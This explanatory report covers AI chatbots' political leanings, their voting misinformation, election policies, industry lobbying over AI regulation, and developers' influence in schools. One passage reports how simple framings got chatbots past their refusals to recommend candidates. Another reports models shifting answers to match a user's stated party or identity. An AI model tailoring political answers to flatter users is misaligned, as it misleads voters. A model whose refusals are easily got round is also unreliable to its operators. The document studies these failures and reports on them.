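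OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the API with a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation. Most people use the ChatGPT app, which declined to answer the same question, as did the Grok app. This is a fair objection to the claim that ChatGPT tells its users to vote for Democrats. However, other companies build products on the API, and Parikh said that simple prompts got past the apps' refusals and produced largely the same recommendations.

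The percentages are also easy to misread. A model with only a slight preference for one party will name that party nearly every time if it always acts on that preference when forced to choose. The 97% figure therefore shows that the preference is consistent, but is little evidence of how much it would affect an ordinary answer about, say, health policy.

To investigate where the leanings came from, Parikh repeated 30 of the races with web search turned off. The OpenAI model still chose the Democrat in 24, chose the Republican in one and refused to choose in five. Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that the OpenAI model's preference was in its weights, while Grok's came from what it searched for and which sites it used. With search on, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers and posts from X in 41%. The OpenAI model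 relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and it sometimes looked up the Democrat but not the Republican.

If Parikh is right, OpenAI would have to change its training to fix the problem, while xAI could change its search instructions or choice of sources. xAI's fix would be faster, but the company could undo it just as fast. Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. These may be harmless formatting instructions, but outsiders can't check. The test doesn't show that anyone intended Grok's answers to favor Republicans, though Elon Musk has made large donations to them.

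Models also tend to adapt their answers to the user. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. According to Fortune (2025), answers shifted to varying degrees when the user added a line such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic".

Before Japan's February 2026 election, Miyazaki and Hall asked five models to recommend a party to thousands of invented voters. According to a summary from APARC, Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, a voter's policy views changed the chance of a model recommending a given party by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details such as gender or region changed it by at most 7. This is mostly reassuring, since a voter who asks which party fits their views wants an answer based on those views.

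A model that agrees with everyone would not favour either party directly, but it could make people more certain and more likely to vote. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, talking to a model that supported their own candidate raised people's stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points. If one party's supporters used chatbots much more than the other's, the effect could help that party even if the model treated both sides identically. The consultants' survey found similar use among Democratic and Republican voters, so the effect would probably roughly cancel out at present.

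A model's political leaning may do less harm if people know about it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The model persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. Publishing test results like Parikh's might therefore protect voters somewhat, but the distrust would also make people less willing to accept a correction when the model is right.

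### Wrong answers about voting

Even a politically neutral model can keep someone from voting by giving them wrong information about how to vote. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, has been testing seven popular chatbots and search tools with real voters' questions. In October 2026, 13.9% of the tools' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

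The results varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. When a user asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

Anthropic replied that IFPG had run part of the study through the API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said that a separate internal study had found similar results for the API and the web version. IFPG could help settle this by releasing that comparison, and Anthropic could help by releasing error rates for the questions people ask in the app. Until then, one in three is the best available estimate for Claude through the API, and a less certain estimate for the app.

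Voting rules change often and differ between states, so a model that relies on its training data will sometimes give outdated rules. A developer can make the model search the web before it answers, limit the search to official sites, or have the model link to another source instead of answering. These are fairly ordinary engineering choices, and the large differences between chatbots suggest that some companies have made them better than others.

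Searching the web creates a different problem, because campaigns now write pages specifically for chatbots to find and repeat. When IFPG asked about attacks on a candidate, the chatbots generally shifted to less trustworthy sources. They also commonly cited betting markets, a poor substitute for polls, when asked who was winning.

An error rate for English-language questions about deadlines doesn't measure how well models handle disputed claims or answer in other languages. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) used a broader design, with 15 ordinary questions and five about disputed claims for each state. It tested the default consumer models of six developers and compared their answers in English and Spanish. The comparison matters because a Spanish-speaking voter who gets a worse answer may find it harder to check elsewhere.

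### What the companies promise

Prem and Kshirsagar, researchers at Princeton University, compared the developers' published election policies before the midterms. They did not test whether the policies work.

| Company | How to vote | Candidates and issues | Campaign use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answers with data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit | Aims for accuracy and no political bias | Allows work directed by people; bans mass-produced content and microtargeting |
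| Anthropic | Shows a banner linking to TurboVote, run by Democracy Works | Aims for "political even-handedness" | Bans automated messaging, personalised targeting and vote solicitation |
| Google | Sends users to Democracy Works and other outside sources | Aims for neutral answers with a range of perspectives | Requires advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made content |
| Meta | No policy for its chatbot | No policy for its chatbot | Labels AI-made posts and adverts on its platforms |
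| xAI | No AI election policy | No AI election policy | No AI election policy; X labels some misleading posts |
| Microsoft | No separate policy for Copilot | No separate policy for Copilot | Has a team that helps campaigns with AI |

The main change since 2024 is that AI companies let their chatbots answer more election questions. Google generally blocked these questions in Gemini in 2024 and now allows them. This is more useful to voters, who may go to a worse source if a chatbot refuses to answer. But each additional answer could also be wrong or one-sided.

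A written policy does not guarantee good results. Anthropic has one of the more detailed policies, yet Claude had the highest error rate that NPR reported from IFPG's test. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models show 30% less political bias than earlier ones, but it defined and measured that bias itself. A later OpenAI model still picked Democrats 97% of the time in Parikh's test. xAI and Microsoft have published less, so outsiders have no stated commitments to check their models against.

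Users can also get around refusal rules easily. NPR posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots for recommendations. All five declined at first. When the "voter" claimed to be in a hurry and asked for something such as the most left-leaning candidates, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI produced lists, but Gemini did not. A researcher on the IFPG study calls these "leaky refusals".

People disagree about whether this is a failure. A policy specialist at the Brennan Center, which works on voting rights, told NPR that chatbots shouldn't recommend candidates at all. But naming the most left-leaning candidate when someone asks seems closer to answering a factual question than to steering them. A stricter rule would also most hurt people with little time to study a long ballot. The companies' position is harder to defend on clarity, since users can't tell what the rule is when the models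 refuse to recommend anyone and then do something very similar.

### From a laboratory shift to an election margin

Suppose 5 million people vote in a state. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, the share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to the pro-Harris model. Assume that 8% of voters have one such conversation, that every model involved pushes the same candidate, and that half of the effect survives until election day, which is roughly what the study found for Harris votes a month later. The candidate's share of the vote then rises by

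8% × 2.1 × 0.5 = 0.084 percentage points

or 4,200 votes. If these people would otherwise have stayed at home, the margin between the two candidates changes by 4,200. If they would all have voted for the rival, it changes by 8,400, because the rival loses a vote each time the candidate gains one.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 3% | 8% | 20% |
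| Immediate shift (points) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Share left on election day | 14% | 50% | 100% |
| Votes gained out of 5 million | about 440 | 4,200 | 50,000 |

The low case counts only people who want help choosing, and takes the rate at which the effect fades from the study that followed up after five to ten months. The high case uses the survey that found one in five voters consulting chatbots and the shift towards Mark Carney in the Canadian experiment, and assumes the effect doesn't fade. The low case's gain of 440 votes would matter only in an extremely close race, but the high case's 50,000 is one percentage point.

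Even the low case may be too high for everyday use, because all three cases use the effect of a model that was trying to persuade. Someone who asks ChatGPT to compare two candidates gets a much milder answer, and its effect on votes has not been comparably measured. Models that lean in opposite directions would also partly offset each other. If 5% of voters used a model that favoured the Democrat and 3% used one that favoured the Republican equally strongly, the net effect would be the same as if only the Democratic-leaning model were used, by 2% of voters. This is one reason the number of developers matters, since a single dominant chatbot would have no rival to offset its lean.

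The participants also differed from ordinary voters in that they had agreed to take part in a study. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues point out that the long conversations full of information that made their models persuasive may be hard to reproduce outside a survey. People who have little interest in politics are often the easiest to persuade, but they are also the least likely to spend nine minutes discussing it with a chatbot.

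### What would show an effect on a real election

No study has shown that chatbots changed the result of an election. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether this has happened, because most of the evidence they would need is in the developers' records.

Researchers would need to know how many election conversations there were in each state and week, and how many of them were about choosing a candidate. Developers could publish these counts without revealing what any individual wrote. Researchers would also need a dated record of changes to each model, its hidden instructions and its search sources. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a shift in its answers in mid-October came from the developer's changes or from the news.

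The strongest evidence would come from comparing users who were randomly given different versions of a chatbot. Companies often test products this way to see which version works better. If two versions happened to answer political questions differently, researchers could survey volunteers from each group after the election and compare how they had voted. Nobody would have to build a biased model. A simple comparison would need about 40,000 people in each group to reliably detect a one-point difference in a close two-way race. Recruiting that many users would be very expensive for a university, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users could invite them through its own app.

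## How do AI companies shape the laws that govern them?

Congressional staff draft AI bills, committees amend them, and agencies work out how to enforce them. Companies take part at every stage, and much of what they do is legal and useful, but critics say that AI companies have captured the process. The industry has lost its most public fight in the US so far, over state AI laws, but has done better in some less visible ones.

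### Advice and capture

Regulatory capture means steering regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. In the classic 1971 account, the economist George Stigler concluded that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, as Dickinson (2026) recounts in *Law Proofing the Future*. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) are less sweeping in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. They accept that industry plays an important part in making policy, and call it capture when companies co-opt the rules to put private welfare above public welfare.

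Good advice and regulatory capture can lead to the same change in a bill. Suppose a bill gives developers 24 hours to report a serious incident, and a company persuades the committee to allow 15 days. If engineers need that long to find out what happened, the company's advice was good, and the public gets better reports. If they usually know within a day, the public loses two weeks of warning for the company's convenience.

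A law that matches what a company wanted therefore doesn't prove capture. Proof also requires knowing what rule would have served the public, which usually takes an expert with no stake in the answer, and whether the company's pressure changed the outcome, since the committee might have chosen 15 days anyway. Successive drafts, meeting records and written submissions are the best evidence of whether the pressure mattered. Secrecy is a warning sign, because rivals and critics can't answer an argument they never hear, but it doesn't prove capture either.

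People use "regulatory capture" to describe two opposite fears. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly worried that AI companies would get weak rules or none. Dickinson worries that big technology companies will shape new AI laws to protect their position against smaller rivals. A developer can therefore be accused of capture whether it opposes a rule or supports it.

### The channels of influence

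Lobbying is the easiest form of influence to measure, because US companies must disclose what they spend on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the watchdog group POGO. That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

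That is less than the AI industry's super PACs spent on one election, but the total leaves out Google, Meta, Microsoft, the trade associations and all lobbying in the states. It also combines spending by companies that want different things. Nvidia sells chips, so it cares a great deal about export controls. The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

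Companies also supply expertise. When a US agency proposes a rule, it must generally invite public comments and consider them. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which well-resourced companies gain control by submitting large amounts of technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They found nearly the opposite in comments of equal length, where universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

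This is decent evidence against capture through written comments, but citation counts are a weak measure of who persuades officials. A company may cite few sources because officials already treat it as an authority, or because it makes its main case in meetings. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited about 1.7 times as much as the businesses did and relied more on legal and government sources. Many of the proposals have not yet led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues could not test whose comments had an effect. They also found that 38 organisations made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. Thirteen of these were civil society groups and ten were businesses, so industry isn't alone in giving regulators its own research.

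Agenda-setting, which means influencing which questions legislators ask, was the channel of industry influence that experts named most often. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, ahead of advocacy (13) and influence over academic research (10). One example is an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. CCIA's economist attributes about $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Even if legislators doubt it, starting a hearing from that figure will lead them to spend more time on the cost of state laws and less on the harms those laws prevent.

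Hiring former officials gives a company knowledge and contacts. Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder and adviser at Mistral, a French AI developer. Governments also hire from companies, partly because few other people understand the technology. The risk is that officials will be lenient with companies they might later work for, or keep seeing problems the way a former employer did.

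A company can also threaten to leave. At a December 2026 panel, CCIA president Matt Schruers said that inconsistent state rules could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This may be an honest forecast, and small firms in particular might have little choice but to withdraw. But legislators can't easily tell a forecast from a bluff, and a company can withdraw a closed model from a state much more easily than a factory.

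### Counting mechanisms of capture

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) has the longest list of ways AI companies shape the laws that govern them. It sorts 27 mechanisms into five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The paper identifies 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

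The study counted reports of behaviour that could lead to regulatory capture, not laws that had been captured. It acknowledges that its results can't show whether any mechanism affected regulation. It also counted some behaviour that is quite far from the usual meaning of capture, such as breaking copyright law or hyping a product.

The findings also depend on the sample, which took 75 articles from Reuters and 25 from the researchers' own discussion forum, the latter all chosen because they dealt with regulation and capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The difference probably reflects what Reuters covers more than how much lobbying goes on. Two people labelled each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They settled the rest by discussion and dropped labels they couldn't agree on.

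The list is useful for knowing what to look for, but it only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. That conclusion would need evidence about laws as well as about news reports.

### The fight over preemption

Since 2025 the industry's main aim in Washington has been federal preemption of state AI laws. Congress has rarely passed AI legislation, while states enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills that CCIA counted in 2025.

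What preemption does depends on whether the federal rule is a ceiling or a floor. Suppose that federal law gives developers 15 days to report an incident and a state gives them three. Under a ceiling, the state's rule is void and developers everywhere have 15 days. Under a floor, the state can keep its stricter rule, and only states with weaker rules or none have to move. The main proposals show how far the politics have shifted:

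| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Clause in a budget bill | Ten-year moratorium | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Federal lawsuits; loss of some broadband money | In force |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Three-year bar on laws about developing models | Sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
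| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bar on new duties in three areas | One sponsor is rewriting it |
| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Only weaker state laws give way | Full text not yet released |

After the 99 to 1 vote, President Trump tried to get around Congress with an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, as saying that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The order can make a state law expensive to defend, though it doesn't formally eliminate any.

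The clearest case is Colorado, where Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to block the state's AI Act. Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case against the state. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). In May, before any court had ruled on the suits, the governor signed a replacement law built mainly around notices. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". State politicians may well have had their own doubts about the old law, but a developer and the federal government had given them a strong reason to act on those doubts.

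Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were working on a federal AI standard. In late May the ITI Institute, a nonprofit belonging to a tech trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that want federal law to preempt state AI laws. The group included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and aides to two leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026). Four days after the aides returned, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, and the trade association praised it.

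The timing is poor evidence that the trip shaped the draft, though it looks bad. The text is 269 pages long, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it as long expected, so most of it must have existed before the trip. The trade association also wanted safety standards to be voluntary, but the draft would require large developers to undergo outside audits twice a year. The trip is better evidence of access, because aides who would handle the bill spent three days hearing mostly from one side, at that side's expense. Comparing the draft with later versions and with what the companies asked for in Austin would give better evidence of the trip's effect.

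Supporters of preemption have a reasonable case. Schruers pointed out that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while others limit the personal data they can use to do it. A single standard would be simpler, especially for small firms that can't afford lawyers in 50 states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year bar on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI," though he agreed that catastrophic risks are a federal matter.

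The draft drew opposition from both parties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads a group that favours regulation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran adverts in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make it harmful overall.

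The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced in July, would bar states from adding duties only on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. After the Democrats' victory in November, Trahan announced that her revised version would let stronger state laws stand. Obernolte has not signed on. Her version would give the industry much less than it wanted, since companies would still have to comply with the strictest state's law.

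### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic has opposed the trade groups for much of this fight. In 2025 it lobbied against the moratorium on state laws, according to Albergotti's Semafor report *Sources*, and then endorsed SB 53, California's frontier AI law. In June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Many of the company's usual allies were therefore shocked when, on 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices.

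Anthropic's draft bill would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and submit to regular checks by independent evaluators. Developers could choose and pay these evaluators, as long as the pay did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. In exchange, the bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

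The most disputed part of Anthropic's proposed bill was the government's power to stop a model. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

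Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected the objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, argued that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law because the government would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer, and state courts would lose powers they have now. Bullock called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He also warned that without government licences, evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Alex Bores, who had lost his congressional primary in June, said the bill did not meet the standard Anthropic had set that same month, when it said that only a federal law at least as strong as its full proposals would justify preemption.

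The damage threshold is somewhat less open to criticism than critics suggest, because it applies to the harm a model might do. None of the recent incidents with AI agents caused close to $1 billion in damage, but even a minor incident could reveal a risk above the threshold. Proving to a judge that the risk is imminent would be harder.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, criticized the bill from the opposite direction. He said its lower threshold for what counts as a frontier model could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

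Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's June proposals as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. He promised to rewrite the preemption clause so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in requiring developers to be able to shut a model down. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to revisit them. He defended the need for a court order as a guard against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said Anthropic was also working on ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

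Mowshowitz welcomed one feature, which would let a court halt a model's use inside the company as well as its release. He rejected Cimino's comparison with workplace safety law, under which a judge can order a halt to a dangerous condition before hearing from the employer. He thought courts needed to be able to act at least that quickly on a frontier model, because some mistakes with it may be permanent.

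The Trump administration barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. That experience gives the company a selfish reason to want a judge to check the government's power to stop models, and also a fairly good public-interest reason. Bullock, too, thought weaker emergency powers might make sense if one didn't trust the president to use them responsibly.

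The draft has not become law, so it is at most an attempt at capture. More troubling is that the public learned of it through a leak. Without the leak, a member of Congress could have introduced a version of it, and voters would have had no way to know which clauses came from a company the bill would regulate. Within two days of the leak, Anthropic had promised changes to several of the clauses its critics disliked most.

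### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice that developers helped write spells out how to meet them. Birhane and colleagues, citing a critique by Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, say the code grew weaker at each stage of drafting, until protections for human rights became optional. They did not do their own comparison of the drafts.

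Besides putting pressure on the code, companies have pushed the European Commission to "simplify" the AI Act. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission took up the idea uncritically before the law was fully in effect. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory obtained documents on the earlier lobbying and concluded that years of direct pressure, "covert groups" and tech-funded experts had reduced safety obligations and won exemptions for some important products.

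This is a better case for capture than the Austin trip because successive drafts changed in one direction, but the drafts do not show who caused the changes. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has called for deregulation, and German officials want to keep their country attractive to tech companies, so some governments may have wanted a weaker code without much persuasion. Matching each deletion to the submissions that asked for it would help settle this. The case for capture would be strong if human rights protections disappeared soon after three developers objected to them and no government had raised the point.

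### How well the capture thesis holds up

AI companies have not fully captured American lawmaking. The moratorium lost by 99 votes to 1, and Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, which the governor signed even though CCIA had testified against it and asked him to veto it.

The companies also disagree with each other, so legislators can check one developer's arguments against another's. They can't do this where the companies' interests coincide. When Anthropic endorsed California's law, it still said that frontier safety is "best addressed at the federal level", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Every developer might also like to choose its own auditor, and legislators may not hear the case against that from any of them.

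The fear that big developers want strict rules to shut out small ones has less support. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It also predicts that many other groups would lobby an AI regulator, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens. The recent federal bills mostly spare small firms. The Great American AI Act's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

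The industry's influence looks stronger in places that get less attention. Colorado weakened its law after a lawsuit, and Nvidia got its export decision from the administration without a vote in Congress. A single developer may also be able to stall a bill. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a planned Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. A one-line Newsquawk item citing unnamed sources later said that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold. If true, that would be a lot of power for one company, but the item doesn't say what Anthropic objected to, and the company may have wanted a stricter bill.

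To limit the industry's influence, Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with independent funding and stronger transparency rules. A simple first step would be for members of Congress to publish any bill text a company gives them, with the date and the company's name. Anyone could then compare it with the bill the member introduces.

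## What influence do AI developers gain over schools and universities?

AI developers supply American schools and universities with chatbots, teacher training and money. This gives them, especially Google, a good deal of influence over which tools students use. It is much less clear whether they also influence what students learn or what they think about AI.

Changes in a school's AI supplier and changes in its teaching don't always go together. A school can replace ChatGPT with Gemini without altering a single lesson. Teaching can also change without the school buying anything, as when a teacher comes back from a workshop and starts letting pupils plan essays with a chatbot.

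### Why developers want to be in schools

Education is still a small market for AI. Share My Lesson's *Big Tech Goes to School* cites an analysis that valued it at $730 million in 2026 and projected $18.5 billion by 2036. Microsoft has announced a $4 billion programme of AI training, research and free tools, and Google has promised $1 billion for education and job training. Part of that is free software, but the companies are clearly not making these commitments for the sake of current sales.

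Critics think AI developers want students to become customers later. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, accuses Google of "developing lifetime brand loyalty", according to Times Leader's *Google will cut off search access for students*.

Suppose a free account costs a developer $10 a year, and it gives 100,000 students accounts for four years, for a total of $4 million. If 5% of them later pay $20 a month for a subscription they wouldn't otherwise have bought, the developer takes in

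5,000 × $240 = $1.2 million a year

and recovers the cost of the gift in a little over three years, ignoring the cost of serving those subscribers. These numbers are invented, but they show that the gift can pay off even if 95% of the students never spend anything. On the other hand, a student can switch chatbots in a minute, so the habit may not last.

Once a school district has its classes, files and logins on one company's system, switching is slow and expensive, and the company can add AI to products that teachers already depend on. Student data could also help a developer improve its models. A developer whose chatbot works as a tutor also decides how it explains things, and those explanations could have a political lean like the kind researchers have found in chatbots' voting advice.

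### The teachers' academy

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union, announced a training academy with about $23 million from three AI companies over five years. Microsoft is giving $12.5 million, OpenAI $8 million plus $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic $500,000, according to Castanet's *Big Tech is paying millions to train teachers on AI*. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, a tenth of the national total. The companies' contribution comes to less than $60 per teacher, a small sum if the training affects how they teach for years.

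The union started the talks, according to its president, Randi Weingarten. Under the terms, educators design and lead the training, the union owns the materials, and sessions use several companies' tools. At a workshop in San Antonio, about 50 teachers made lesson plans with ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and two tools designed for schools. Google doesn't fund the academy and Anthropic does, yet Gemini was on the reported list and Claude was not. This is decent evidence that the funders don't pick the tools, though it comes from only one workshop.

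The funders share an interest in teachers using AI at all, and these terms do less about that. The trainer in San Antonio told the room that AI, "like it or not, is part of our world". She may well have thought so without any funding, as many teachers do. But an academy that depends on AI companies for money would find it awkward to teach that young children should not use chatbots, especially as the five years run out and it needs new funds.

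Weingarten defends taking the money on the grounds that nobody else was helping. The Trump administration has urged companies to pay for AI education, and the largest teachers' union, the National Education Association, took a smaller grant of $325,000 from Microsoft on similar terms. If the alternative was no training, the AFT probably made the right choice, since students would have used chatbots anyway. Passing the same money through an independent foundation would have given the companies less influence.

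### The agreement with Anthropic

The academy also writes rules for AI companies. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic signed the academy's safety and privacy standard, which Microsoft had adopted in September. Anthropic's version covers Claude for Teachers, which is free for teachers this year.

The National Academy for AI Instruction's *National AI Safety & Privacy Standard* (2026) forbids a company to train models on data from students or teachers, with a narrow exception for safety and security. It defines student data broadly, including prompts, grades and anything the product retains about a student. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that schools decide how long the company keeps the data, and that the company must tell families what it collects and where its product falls short. The agreement lasts two years, and the academy can expel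 a company that commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it in time.

The standard has some large gaps. It leaves out general-purpose products, so a teacher who pastes a pupil's essay into an ordinary Claude account gets no protection from it. Education Week's *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (2026) reports that the standard also wouldn't necessarily cover other companies' education tools built on Claude, and that districts have to opt in for future contracts. Anthropic also gave up less than Microsoft did, because Claude for Teachers has no tools for students.

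Companies may still use "telemetry", technical data about use with identities removed, to improve their products, but not to train generative models. Sparks (2026) notes in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that removing identities doesn't guarantee anonymity. Someone might identify a pupil by combining a teacher's notes on a reading disability with details from the pupil's essay.

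Enforcement is the weakest part of Microsoft's AI safety deal with a teachers union. When a reporter asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, what would happen if the company failed to fix a breach, he pointed to its contracts with individual districts and said that the remedies "can vary" (Mother Jones, *A teachers union and Microsoft just made an AI safety deal*, 2026). A district with a large legal department will probably get more from these contracts than a rural district with 800 pupils.

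The academy also certifies companies that fund it. Anthropic provides about 2% of the money, which gives it little leverage, but Microsoft provides more than half. The strict ban on training makes it less likely that the funders wrote the standard to suit themselves. The academy's independence would be better tested if Microsoft broke the rules and the academy had to decide whether to expel its largest funder.

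Golin welcomed the Microsoft deal but said it "elides the most important question" of whether students should use AI products in school at all, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*. He wants laws that state attorneys general and families can enforce. The union leaders who negotiated the standard also want government rules. They are still negotiating with OpenAI and have no agreement with Google, whose products matter most in schools.

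### California State University and ChatGPT

California State University (Cal State), the largest public four-year system in the US, announced in February 2025 that it would give everyone on its 23 campuses ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for universities. It paid OpenAI $17 million for 18 months, without competing bids. In a student newspaper article, *A dirty secret in disguise*, DeHoyos complained that the chief procurement officer had signed the contract for the trustees without the faculty's consent. An officer of the student association said that nobody had consulted or warned the association, according to CalMatters' *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026).

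Cal State disclosed the price, but some of its reasoning came out only through internal documents. NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) quotes one from December 2024 that described a partnership with OpenAI as "a huge branding opp[ortunity]". Cal State replied that the document showed how thoughtfully it had chosen, and that OpenAI was the most cost-effective option. That may be true, but outsiders can't verify it without bids to compare.

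Other planning documents, which a former student obtained through a public records request, relate more directly to influence over teaching. *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that they describe training sessions and apprenticeships at technology companies that would supply "a pipeline of AI-skilled graduates". Companies that help define what graduates need to know can affect courses without changing a syllabus themselves. The documents are plans, though, and don't show that any course changed.

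By March 2026 more than 3,000 people, including more than 1,600 Cal State faculty, students and alumni, had signed a petition against renewing the ChatGPT Edu contract. They objected that the product was not designed for education and that Cal State was closing programmes and laying off staff. The contract cost about $11 million a year, so cancelling it would have covered roughly 8% of that year's $144 million budget cut.

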